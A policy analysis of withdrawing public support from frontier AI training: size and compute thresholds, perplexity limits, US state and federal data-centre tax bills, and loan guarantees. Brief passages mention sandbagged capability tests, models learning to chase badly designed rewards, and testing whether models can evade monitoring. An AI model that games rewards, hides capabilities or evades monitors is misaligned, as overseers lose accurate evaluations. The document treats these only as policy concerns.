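Inspectors can see a building's size, but a definition based on size also covers data centres that do no AI training. Minnesota's 2025 definition, as quoted in American Experiment's *Data center regulation bill to pass today*, covers facilities designed for a load of 100 megawatts or more whose primary purpose is storing, managing and processing digital data. It would include a site of that size used only to stream films. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's tax proposal is also based on data centres rather than training.

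A bill in the Wisconsin Legislature is one of the few texts that connect such a definition to subsidies. It would forbid anyone to operate a data centre until the state had met 14 conditions, including ending state and local subsidies. A facility counts as a data centre if its main purpose is handling digital data and it has at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of space or a demand of 100 megawatts. Ten thousand square feet is about twice the size of a basketball court, so a hospital group's server building could qualify on floor area alone.

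The server count is just as crude. Five thousand ordinary web servers might draw 2.5 megawatts in total. But Nvidia sells AI systems in which 72 chips share a rack and work almost as one machine. If the law counted each rack as a server, 5,000 servers would hold 360,000 chips and need about 720 megawatts.

A short calculation connects the size of a building to the size of a training run:

days = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

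Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. A site with 70,000 chips of that speed, running at 40 per cent of their peak, performs 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If every chip works on the same training run without a break, the site reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four days and 10^26 in about 41. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment, the site draws 98 megawatts, just under Minnesota's threshold.

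Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many data centres were using in 2026, peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The table assumes that each Blackwell chip draws 2 kilowatts and runs at the same 40 per cent utilisation, which is optimistic for 8-bit training.

| Chip | Chips on a site of about 100 MW | Days to reach 10^26 | Power needed to reach 10^26 in 90 days |
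|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 70,000 | 41 | 45 MW |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 50,000 | 23 | 26 MW |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 50,000 | 12 | 13 MW |

A developer that can take three months to train a model needs only about a quarter of Minnesota's 100 megawatts. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, and a 26-megawatt site could have trained any of those in three months. The next generation of chips will need even less power.

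Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) includes bills with lower thresholds. A California bill covers computer rooms with as little as 500 kilowatts of equipment, and a Colorado bill starts at 30 megawatts. Colorado's bill also covers several new data centres with a combined load of more than 60 megawatts, which would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rule by splitting one project into smaller ones. But lower thresholds cover more ordinary data centres, so size is more useful for deciding who must report than for deciding who loses support. A state could require the owner of any site above 25 megawatts to disclose which companies use its chips.

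### Reversing a definition written to grant support

The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, comes closer to naming frontier AI training. It defines a data-centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Training is only one of the four uses listed, so a site that does no training can qualify. A project is eligible for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

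The order tells the Commerce Department to offer these projects financial support, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy their output. It also tells other agencies to list existing programmes that could help. A later president or Congress could keep the list but forbid agencies to use those programmes for the same projects, so officials wouldn't have to search the budget for relevant support.

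The definition would need rewriting, because companies would now want to fall outside it. A sponsor seeking a loan has good reason to show that its project is dedicated to AI. If that description disqualified the project, the sponsor could set aside a tenth of the building for ordinary cloud customers and argue that the site was not dedicated to AI. It could also put new chips in an old data centre, which might add no load, or split a 120-megawatt project between two sponsors.

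Other parts of the order would become too broad if they were simply reversed. The order extends eligibility to factories that make transformers, gas turbines and chips, so the reversed version would deny aid to a transformer factory that mainly supplied ordinary power grids. A secretary's power to add any deserving project would become a power to deny aid to any company the administration disliked.

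A workable rule might reverse the burden of proof by denying support to any facility that can supply more than 25 megawatts to AI chips, counting linked sites together, unless the owner shows that no frontier developer uses those chips. This rule would depend on the facility's physical capacity, not the sponsor's stated purpose. The owner would have to provide the evidence because it already holds the leases.

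### Naming companies

Defining the covered companies by their conduct is safer than naming them. A law could cover, for example, any company that, with its affiliates, has trained a model above the compute threshold in the past three years. A list of the few companies that train frontier models would be clear on the day it passed, but it would miss the next developer to enter the field. In the United States, a listed company could also sue under the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people or companies without a trial. A court might well decide that losing a subsidy is not a punishment, but the case could take years.

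A definition based on companies covers far more than training. A complete ban on support for xAI's parent, SpaceX, could affect public money for rockets, and Google would lose support for data centres that run its maps and email. The definition also misses firms that help with training but do none of it, such as a landlord that leases a whole building to Anthropic or a separate company that borrows money to buy chips and rent them out.

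### Testing finished models

Most supporters of the safety argument care about capability, which Epoch AI now summarises in a single number by combining results from many benchmarks. A capability threshold would cover an efficient developer that stayed below a compute threshold. It could also cover a university that had cheaply adapted a strong downloadable model.

Timing is a bigger problem, because officials approve a tax break years before anyone can test the models it helps to train. They could demand the money back if a later model scored above the threshold, but by then the training would be over, and a developer might be willing to train the model anyway and repay. A developer could also avoid repayment by not drawing out the model's full capabilities during the test. Testing is also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty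 and colleagues, 2026), from the research group METR, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in the models it evaluates.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure that does not depend on particular tasks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. The test applies to a model after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens,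 and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The post predicts new transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.7. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also backed perplexity, alongside other tests, as a basis for capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that nobody has yet set a first limit or a date for one.

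Scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness, and Microsoft's AI chief also raised it. One reason, thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a page into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the page equally well, but the first has the better score per token. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a common set of test documents that no developer had trained on.

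Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own, but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, set OpenAI's losses against a version of Epoch AI's capability scale that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
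|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, three Claude models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that developers would find ways to game the metric, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan prefers a mix of measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors.

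Perplexity would be a poor measure for deciding who receives public money, and neither company suggested using it that way. A developer could use a subsidy for reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable without changing the model's perplexity score. A compute threshold that includes reinforcement learning would at least count that training.

### When the same chips train and serve models

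None of these definitions deals with a company that does other work as well as frontier training. A legislature might want to support a developer's service for hospitals without funding its next model. The most obvious method, tracing the money by requiring the company to spend public funds only on inference, can still allow a subsidy to increase training. Suppose a developer plans to spend $6 billion on training and $4 billion on inference, and the government gives it $1 billion for inference only. The developer spends the grant as promised, cuts its own inference spending to $3 billion and puts the $1 billion it has saved into training. Its accounts show that no public money paid for training, yet its training budget has risen to $7 billion.

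The condition is guaranteed to have an effect only if the grant exceeds what the developer would have spent on customers anyway. With a grant of $5 billion, at least $1 billion has to pay for additional service. Grants are rarely that large compared with frontier developers' budgets. Tracing works much better for university time on a public supercomputer, where there is little other spending to redirect and the operator can check what ran.

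Companies can use many of the same chips for training and inference. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 for inference leaves more of its other chips free for training, so a subsidy restricted to inference at Colossus 1 could still support training at another site.

Officials could instead measure the share of a company's chip use that goes to training and withhold that share of its support. An estimated share of at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending goes to training, research and internal use. At 66 per cent, a sales-tax exemption worth $530 million would shrink by about $350 million, to $180 million. The company would also have a reason to train less, since each extra percentage point of training would cost it $5.3 million.

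The company could avoid that cost if officials measured each building separately. Suppose it has two identical data centres, only one of them subsidised, and divides its computing equally between training and inference. It could move all its inference into the subsidised building, keep the full subsidy and train as much as before. If officials measured the whole company instead, training would still be 50 per cent of its computing, and the company would lose half the subsidy.

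Someone also has to decide what each computing job is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address this question for a different policy, a limit on the compute that companies may use to improve AI. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that use little compute. Their simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they favour a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models. To apply the narrower rule to a tax break, auditors would need access to a developer's internal records every year, which a tax office might manage for five companies but not for every tenant of every data centre.

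The remaining option is to bar support for any company that trains above the compute threshold, whatever it says the money is for. A company could then no longer use a grant for serving customers to free up its own money for training, because it would get no grant. Officials would need to establish only whether each company trains above the threshold, rather than track a percentage that changes every month. However, a company already over the threshold would lose no further support by training more, so the bar discourages a first frontier run more than later ones.

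Two changes would make the bar narrower and harder to avoid. It could apply only to support for chips, data centres, their land and power, and general-purpose finance, so that SpaceX could still receive help with rockets. Some of that help might free cash for xAI, but preventing this would mean judging every public contract the group holds. The bar could also apply to landlords, in proportion to the space they lease to barred companies. If Anthropic leased 60 per cent of a supported data centre, the landlord would lose 60 per cent of the support. The lease shows who uses the chips, so nobody would have to inspect what the chips were doing.

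This version would still deny Google a tax break for servers that handle only email. That is a drawback if the purpose is to prevent waste, which is no reason to treat those servers differently from another company's. It is easier to accept if the purpose is safety, since Google could use any tax it saves on email servers to train Gemini.

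## How US states and Congress are withdrawing data-centre tax breaks

State legislators and members of Congress are trying to end or restrict tax breaks for data centres, mainly because of lost revenue and rising electricity bills. No American law yet withdraws support specifically from frontier AI training. By early February 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had proposed at least 27 bills to end these tax breaks or tighten their conditions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026). Several states have since changed their rules. Congress has enacted nothing, but the party behind most of the federal proposals will control both houses from January 2027.

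### How the exemptions grew

At least 37 states offer incentives that data centres can claim, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count in States Newsroom's *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* (2026). States adopted them to draw projects away from one another, and each now needs them just to match its neighbours' offers.

The exemptions generally had no upper limit, so they cost more as companies bought more equipment. Texas's exemption cost $14.6 million in its first two years after 2013, and the state expects to forgo about $3.3 billion in the next two, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*. At the state's 6.25 per cent sales tax rate, those amounts correspond to untaxed purchases of about $234 million and $53 billion. Maryland's exemption cost $22 million in its first four years, half of it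 in 2024. Georgia expects to lose at least $2.5 billion in 2026, more than seven times its earlier estimate.

### Repeals, pauses and conditions

Pennsylvania's legislature went furthest, passing a repeal in late June 2026 of tax breaks that had stood for five years, as Corbley reports in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (2026). Texas may also repeal its tax breaks. Senator Joan Huffman filed a bill to do so in November, with a majority of the state senate as joint authors. Under the bill, existing exemptions would expire on the day the law took effect, and the state would reject pending applications.

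Virginia came close to repealing its data-centre tax exemption, which cost $1.6 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. The state Senate voted to end the exemption from 1 January 2027, with 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in favour, but the House of Delegates wanted to keep it. Governor Abigail Spanberger argued that repeal would break a promise to companies that had already invested. The legislature adjourned in March without a budget. The Senate then offered to replace its repeal with a fee on data centres that would have raised $582 million in the first budget year and $1.2 billion in the second, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*.

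Virginia's final deal kept the exemption. Data centres instead pay a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on their electricity, including power they generate themselves, from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028, Techstrong IT reports. The state can keep at most $600 million a year from the tax, less than a third of the value of the exemption, which Particle News' *Virginia Democrats Strike Deal to Temporarily Tax Data Center Power* puts at nearly $2 billion a year. Revenue would reach the cap if data centres drew about 6.2 gigawatts all year. Further growth would bring the state no more money from the tax but would still add to the cost of the exemption.

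In Ohio, a state authority decides on each application for an exemption, so Governor Mike DeWine could pause new agreements without waiting for a law. He did so after reports that existing agreements had cost far more than projected, but those agreements remain in force. Google, Meta and Amazon each have one worth roughly $600 million over 40 years, and officials have said the eventual cost could be much higher, according to WOWO's *Ohio Sen. Bernie Moreno Calls for End to Data Center Tax Subsidies*.

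A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in June would generally halve the state's data-centre tax exemption, but allow 75 per cent for projects on former industrial land with their own power supply, according to Route Fifty's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026). House Bill 957 would make DeWine's pause on the tax break permanent. It would also spare existing agreements, according to Columbus Free Press' *Ohio Lawmakers Move to Make DeWine's Data Center Tax Break Halt Permanent*, so Ohio would continue to forgo tax revenue under them for decades.

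Some states have kept their main exemption but narrowed it. The Associated Press reported that in 2025 Minnesota ended the sales-tax exemption on electricity for its largest data centres, charged them a fee for their power use and increased scrutiny of their water use. Washington State's change matters more for AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs*, the state has taxed replacement servers since 1 July 2026 but still exempts a new data centre's original equipment. A company that replaces its chips every three years therefore gets the exemption only on its first set.

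In 2025, Florida ended its tax exemption for data centres below 100 megawatts but kept it for larger ones, which are the most likely to train frontier models. Alabama's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 to cut the longest tax abatements from 30 years to 20, unless a company invests enough in the community, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Senate sends bill to limit data center tax breaks to governor* (2026). A separate Alabama bill would extend the incentive programme from 2028 to 2032.

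Even after a data-centre exemption is repealed, data centres can still claim tax relief open to businesses in general. Maine dealt with this by excluding data centres from its business equipment exemption and a general incentive programme, according to ION Analytics' *Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026). In 2021, Oklahoma similarly barred new data centres from a property-tax exemption meant for manufacturers.

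States are still competing for data centres. South Dakota, Colorado and New Hampshire have created new incentives, though with restrictions. Each repeal elsewhere makes the remaining offers more attractive, because a data centre that no longer gets an exemption in Pennsylvania, for example, can still get one in Virginia.

### Denying the write-off in every state

A federal rule would apply in every state. On 17 September 2026, Representatives Kristen McDonald Rivet, Don Davis and Chris Pappas introduced the Reverse Big Ugly Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, whose title mocks the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. The bill would stop data centres from writing off equipment immediately and from claiming Opportunity Zone tax breaks, according to Pappas's *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026). It would apply to data centres above 50 megawatts,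 according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

Opportunity Zones are designated low-income areas. An investor who moves a capital gain into one can postpone the tax on that gain and, after ten years, pays no tax on the new investment's growth. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, an investor who put $200 million into a data centre in such a zone and sold the stake ten years later for $300 million would save $20 million in tax on the growth. Pappas argued for the bill by citing electricity costs, water and cuts to public health insurance, and did not mention the risks of AI training.

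Two other bills overlap with this one. Republican senator Josh Hawley's would deny data centres only the Opportunity Zone benefits. Democratic senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, introduced on 21 July, would deny AI data centres the immediate write-off. The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Under the bill, a data centre with a good enough green-building certificate could keep the write-off, according to another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). This exemption would therefore apply even if the owner used the building to train the world's largest model.

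### Taxing away the states' offers

In early September, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, proposed a federal tax equal to 100 per cent of any incentive that a state or local government gives a data centre (Staver, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*, 2026). The tax is meant to make state incentives worthless. Akin describes the bill that followed, the RECLAIM Act, as covering large AI data centres.

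Moreno had already objected to Ohio's deal with Ark Data Centers, which received a sales-tax break worth $4.5 million for an expansion that was to create ten full-time jobs. Under a tax like Moreno's, Ohio could still grant the break, but Ark would owe $4.5 million to the federal treasury. Ohio would lose the revenue without helping the company, so it would do better to collect the sales tax.

In the earlier example, two governments each spent $4 billion on subsidies to compete for data centres worth $12 billion. If a tax cancelled the benefit of a subsidy, the subsidy would attract no extra data centres. The government offering it would still host half of them, worth $6 billion, but would keep only $2 billion after paying for the subsidy. It would therefore gain by dropping the subsidy, whatever its rival did.

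Americans for Tax Reform objects that it is unclear how officials would calculate or collect the tax. A sales-tax exemption is easy to value from the company's invoices, but a new road to the site or a cheap plot of land is harder to value. Officials would also have to decide whether an exemption for all business equipment counts as an incentive.

The two law firms describe the bill's treatment of federal tax breaks differently. Mayer Brown says it would prohibit data centres from using the immediate write-off and Opportunity Zones. Akin says in one place that the bill denies federal incentives, but in another that it does so through a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. A binding ban would cost a large data centre tens of millions of dollars.

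### The Senate Finance plan

The most detailed plan comes from the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee. Their August paper proposes withdrawing existing tax breaks and introducing a new tax on data centres' receipts. Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, will become its chairman in 2027. He released the promised draft bill on 23 October, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

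The paper would deny new data centres the immediate write-off, Opportunity Zone benefits and the favourable tax treatment of real estate investment trusts (REITs). A REIT owns property and can deduct the dividends it pays, so it pays little tax on its rental income. The October draft narrows the REIT restriction so that it affects only REITs with less than 80 per cent of their stock on a public exchange, and only newly acquired data centres of at least 25 megawatts, according to the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*.

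Cato points out that a listed REIT could buy the same building and keep the tax treatment, which is hard to justify if the treatment is an unnecessary subsidy. The effect on AI chips would also be indirect, because a REIT usually owns the building while a taxable company owns the servers. For investors in the top tax bracket, Cato puts the tax on profits at 33.4 per cent for a REIT and 39.8 per cent for an ordinary company. If the building earned $60 million a year, the difference would be about $3.8 million.

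The draft also denies data centres the research credit, which the August paper did not mention by name. This is the federal tax break most relevant to frontier training, because training new models is a large part of AI companies' research. In October, House members from both parties asked the Treasury to examine reports that companies were claiming the credit for data-centre development costs. Cato, which defends the write-off, calls the research credit a subsidy and wants Congress to repeal it for every company.

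The August paper's restrictions apply to assets that companies buy "to build and supply a new data center". Read literally, this would let a company put new chips in an old building and keep the write-off. Washington State's rule instead taxes replacement equipment and exempts the first set. A law that covered both initial and replacement equipment would leave less room for avoidance.

The tax on receipts has its own definition of a data centre, which covers facilities that mainly contain equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, including those inside larger buildings. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff would exempt internet infrastructure and small computer rooms that a company owns to serve its own workforce, provided the company does not sell AI or cloud services. Small local operators would also be exempt unless they sold to a hyperscaler. The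 paper has no exemption for universities, but a university that gives its researchers free computing time would have few receipts to tax.

The company that runs the data centre and can sell its services (the operator) would owe the tax, even if another company owns the building. An AI developer that rents chips would pay only to the extent that the operator raised its prices.

For all but the largest companies, the tax would fall by the share of assets, measured at original cost, that were in use before 2024. In the paper's example, a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 pays 20 per cent less. The discount would fade quickly for AI data centres as companies replaced their chips.

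Companies could try to avoid a tax on receipts by charging very little. Google, for example, pays no outside supplier when it trains Gemini in its own data centres. The staff would therefore calculate a minimum by adding together part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on the greater of this minimum and its actual receipts.

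The minimum would apply to companies with large data-centre holdings, and the paper suggests a threshold of $25 billion in assets. It would also apply to any facility where more than half is used by one customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. Anthropic spends far more than that on computing, so a data centre that served mainly Anthropic would probably be covered. This customer test comes closer than anything else in the federal designs to identifying frontier developers, though it would also include any company with an equally large cloud bill.

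The paper extends the minimum to data centres that a large company controls through loans or guarantees instead of ownership. This helps address arrangements like Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, but officials would have to prove that the guarantee amounted to control.

The staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, although a developer could train a model in Canada much more easily than in orbit. The paper has a firmer rule for data centres in space, whose operators would pay the tax on any services they sold to Americans. If an operator claimed that its orbiting data centre was a foreign asset, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments.

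### One data centre under each design

Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre opens in 2027, outside any Opportunity Zone. Its 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and their supporting equipment cost $3 billion, and the building costs $1 billion. The owner is profitable and rents out every chip all year at $2 an hour, which brings in $876 million. The state exempts the chips and equipment from its 5.3 per cent sales tax, which saves the owner $159 million.

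The earlier method for valuing the federal write-off gives the cost of losing it:

$3 billion × 0.21 × (1 − 0.876) = $78 million

| Measure | Cost when the data centre opens | Further cost each year |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | $78 million | None |
| Moreno's bill | $159 million, or $237 million with a binding bar on the write-off | None |
| Wyden's draft | $78 million | $17.5 million, if the rate is 2 per cent |
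| Repeal of the state exemption | $159 million | None |
| Virginia's electricity tax | None | $9.6 million until June 2028 |

The table leaves out REITs and the research credit. The state and federal measures also interact. If the state repealed its exemption, Moreno's tax would raise nothing. If the state kept the exemption and the owner could not deduct Moreno's tax from its profits, the owner would be about $33 million worse off than if it had paid the sales tax, which it could have deducted.

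Mayer Brown reports that Wyden's draft does not specify a tax rate, but would set a higher one for data centres that hyperscalers use. The August paper suggested a low single-digit percentage. A 2 per cent tax would take a tenth of an owner's profits if the owner kept 20 cents of each dollar of receipts, and two-fifths if the owner kept 5 cents. Cato warns that in some places the tax could push a data centre's total taxes above its profits. Senator Ruben Gallego's separate proposal for a 10 per cent tax would cost this owner $87.6 million a year.

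The minimum-receipts test matters if the owner rents the chips to a partner at $1 an hour, which cuts its receipts to $438 million. If officials count a fifth of the equipment's cost, a fortieth of the building's and $75 million of running expenses, then add a 20 per cent profit margin, the minimum is $840 million. The owner then owes $16.8 million in tax instead of $8.8 million. The discount still makes the partner's training cheaper, but it no longer saves the owner much tax.

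Together, the write-off and the sales-tax exemption are worth about 6 per cent of what this data centre costs to build. If they were worth the same share of the cost of training compute, the earlier delay formula suggests that withdrawing them everywhere would delay frontier compute by about 16 days. The tax on receipts could add to the delay, but it is a new burden on data centres rather than a withdrawal of support.

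The amounts in the table would be the same if the tenant used its chips to answer customers' questions instead of training models. A 100-megawatt site that stored photographs would also lose the write-off under the House bill and owe the Wyden tax, although its cheaper servers would reduce the cost. Moreno's bill covers large AI data centres, including those used for inference as well as training. Storage would fall outside the bill only if the data centre had no AI business, or if officials could separate the storage from the AI work.

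The size thresholds also exempt some training. At the chip speed and power use assumed earlier, a 49-megawatt data centre with Blackwell chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 47 days and keep every benefit that the House bill removes from larger ones.

The moratorium bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez comes closer to addressing AI training specifically. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it defines an AI data centre as one that is used for large-scale model development or exceeds 20 megawatts, and it requires that future facilities receive no government subsidies. Because either condition is enough, the bill would also cover a data centre above 20 megawatts that has never trained a model.

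### Charging for electricity and permits

Congress has come closest to agreement on electricity. On 16 September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The bill would require states to consider a standard under which large power users pay the full cost of the new power stations and transmission lines they need, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. States could still reject the standard. Microsoft endorsed the bill, while the Data Center Coalition said it was still reviewing the details.

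Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, blocked the bill in the Senate because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that the bill also failed to advance on a 57–43 vote.

A Senate permitting bill released on 30 September would impose binding rules on computing sites of 20 megawatts or more. It counts sites under common control together and phased projects at their full planned size, so companies would gain less by splitting a project. The uses it covers include AI training, inference, cloud computing and cryptocurrency, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). Like the House bill, the Senate bill would stop other customers from subsidising data centres through their electricity bills, but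 would leave the tax breaks in place.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, has proposed allowing only data centres that operate without public subsidies to use fast federal permitting or federal land, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Whether a company would give up its subsidies in exchange depends on how much time it would save. If the invented data centre's $3 billion of equipment would otherwise stand idle, each month saved would avoid about $20 million in financing costs at 8 per cent a year. The owner would give up its $159 million state exemption only for a permit that came at least eight months sooner.

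### Jobs, certainty and relocation

The industry's first argument against repeal is that data centres create jobs. Virginia's tax department says that data-centre companies invested more than $80 billion there and created thousands of jobs over two years, and the electrical workers' union lobbied to keep the exemption. But electricians would lose work only on projects that the exemption had attracted, and the better estimates suggest that these are a minority. The argument is weaker for permanent jobs. Ohio's tax break for Ark works out at $450,000 per job, and the jobs would together pay at most $1.5 million a year.

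The argument that companies need certainty is stronger. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told States Newsroom that companies plan these projects over many years and that abruptly ending an incentive unsettles a whole market. If a company built in Texas because it expected to buy several generations of servers tax-free, Huffman's bill would tax the next generation after the company had already paid for the building. A state that broke such a promise might have to offer more to attract any kind of investment later.

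A legislature can avoid this by sparing existing agreements, as Ohio's House Bill 957 would, but it then gives up much of the saving. It could instead honour the exemption for a fixed period, perhaps long enough for companies to replace their servers once. That seems fairer than either extreme, since few companies can have relied on a tax break for chips that nobody had yet designed.

A state that withdraws its tax breaks alone faces a serious risk that companies will move to other states. Carolina Journal's *Bipartisan bill targets NC data center tax breaks amid AI expansion* reports that the North Carolina Blockchain + AI Initiative, an advocacy coalition, argues that incentives attracted Apple, Google and Microsoft to the state and that repeal would send the wrong signal. To avoid a federal rule, a company would have to leave the country.

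The Tax Foundation warns that some investment would move abroad. But for the hypothetical data centre, the lost write-off is worth only about 2 per cent of the construction cost. Differences in power prices or building delays could easily outweigh that. The Wyden tax would make leaving more attractive, especially for training, which is easier to move. Until the draft specifies how it would treat foreign data centres, the warning applies more to that tax than to the loss of the write-off.

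## Guarantees, equity stakes and promises not to rescue AI companies

A government can lower a developer's costs without giving up tax revenue if it guarantees the developer's debts. The guarantee cuts the developer's interest rate even if the government never has to pay, because lenders have less to lose. The expectation of a rescue, which economists call an implicit guarantee, has a similar effect.

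### What an unused guarantee is worth

Suppose an AI developer borrows $10 billion for a year. Lenders see a 5 per cent chance of default, in which case they would lose 60 per cent of what they are owed. Their expected loss is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent. If safe government debt pays 4 per cent, this formula gives the rate at which lending to the developer pays equally well on average:

interest rate = (1 + safe rate) ÷ (1 − default probability × loss rate × (1 − rescue probability)) − 1

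| Chance that the government repays lenders in full | Interest rate | Developer's saving in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | None |
| 50% | 5.6% | $163 million |
| Certain (a full guarantee) | 4.0% | $322 million |

With a full guarantee, there is a 95 per cent chance that the treasury pays nothing, and the developer still saves $322 million. In the other 5 per cent of cases the treasury pays $6.24 billion, so the guarantee costs it $312 million on average. Without a guarantee, real lenders would probably charge more than 7.2 per cent interest because defaults by AI companies are likely to happen together, which would make the guarantee more valuable.

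The middle row of the table describes an implicit guarantee. It probably isn't a subsidy under the WTO test, because no official has promised anything and lenders' expectation of a rescue is not a financial contribution. If a legislature used the same test in its own law, the law would not cover implicit guarantees.

Risky borrowers, such as heavily indebted developers and data-centre owners, gain the most. If the developer's chance of default were 0.5 per cent, the same 50 per cent chance of rescue would save it only $16 million, so Microsoft gains little. If the owner of the hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre had borrowed $3.2 billion at the rates in the table, a 50 per cent chance of rescue would save it $52 million a year, or about 6 per cent of what its tenants pay for computing.

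The best-known recent example of an almost unused promise is the pandemic pledge by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to buy companies' bonds. The Fed announced it in March 2020 and later set the limit at $750 billion. Companies' borrowing costs fell sharply before the Fed had bought any bonds, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion. Other emergency measures also calmed lenders, so the announcement doesn't explain the whole drop. There seems to be no published estimate of how much hopes of a rescue have lowered AI companies' interest rates.

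### OpenAI and the "backstop"

OpenAI asked for federal help several times in 2025. In a March letter to the White House science office, it recommended tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. It wrote again on 27 October. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), OpenAI wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It also wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries that matter for national defence.

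In early November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data-centre chips. After an outcry, she said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

On 6 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and had discussed them only for American chip factories. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace one that failed. But he added that the administration did want to make permits and power easier to get.

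Altman's denial is compatible with much of what OpenAI had requested, because it did not cover tax credits or guarantees for chip factories. Both could still make training cheaper. The tax credit would have gone directly to data centres, and a guarantee for a chip factory lowers the cost of training if the chipmaker passes on the saving.

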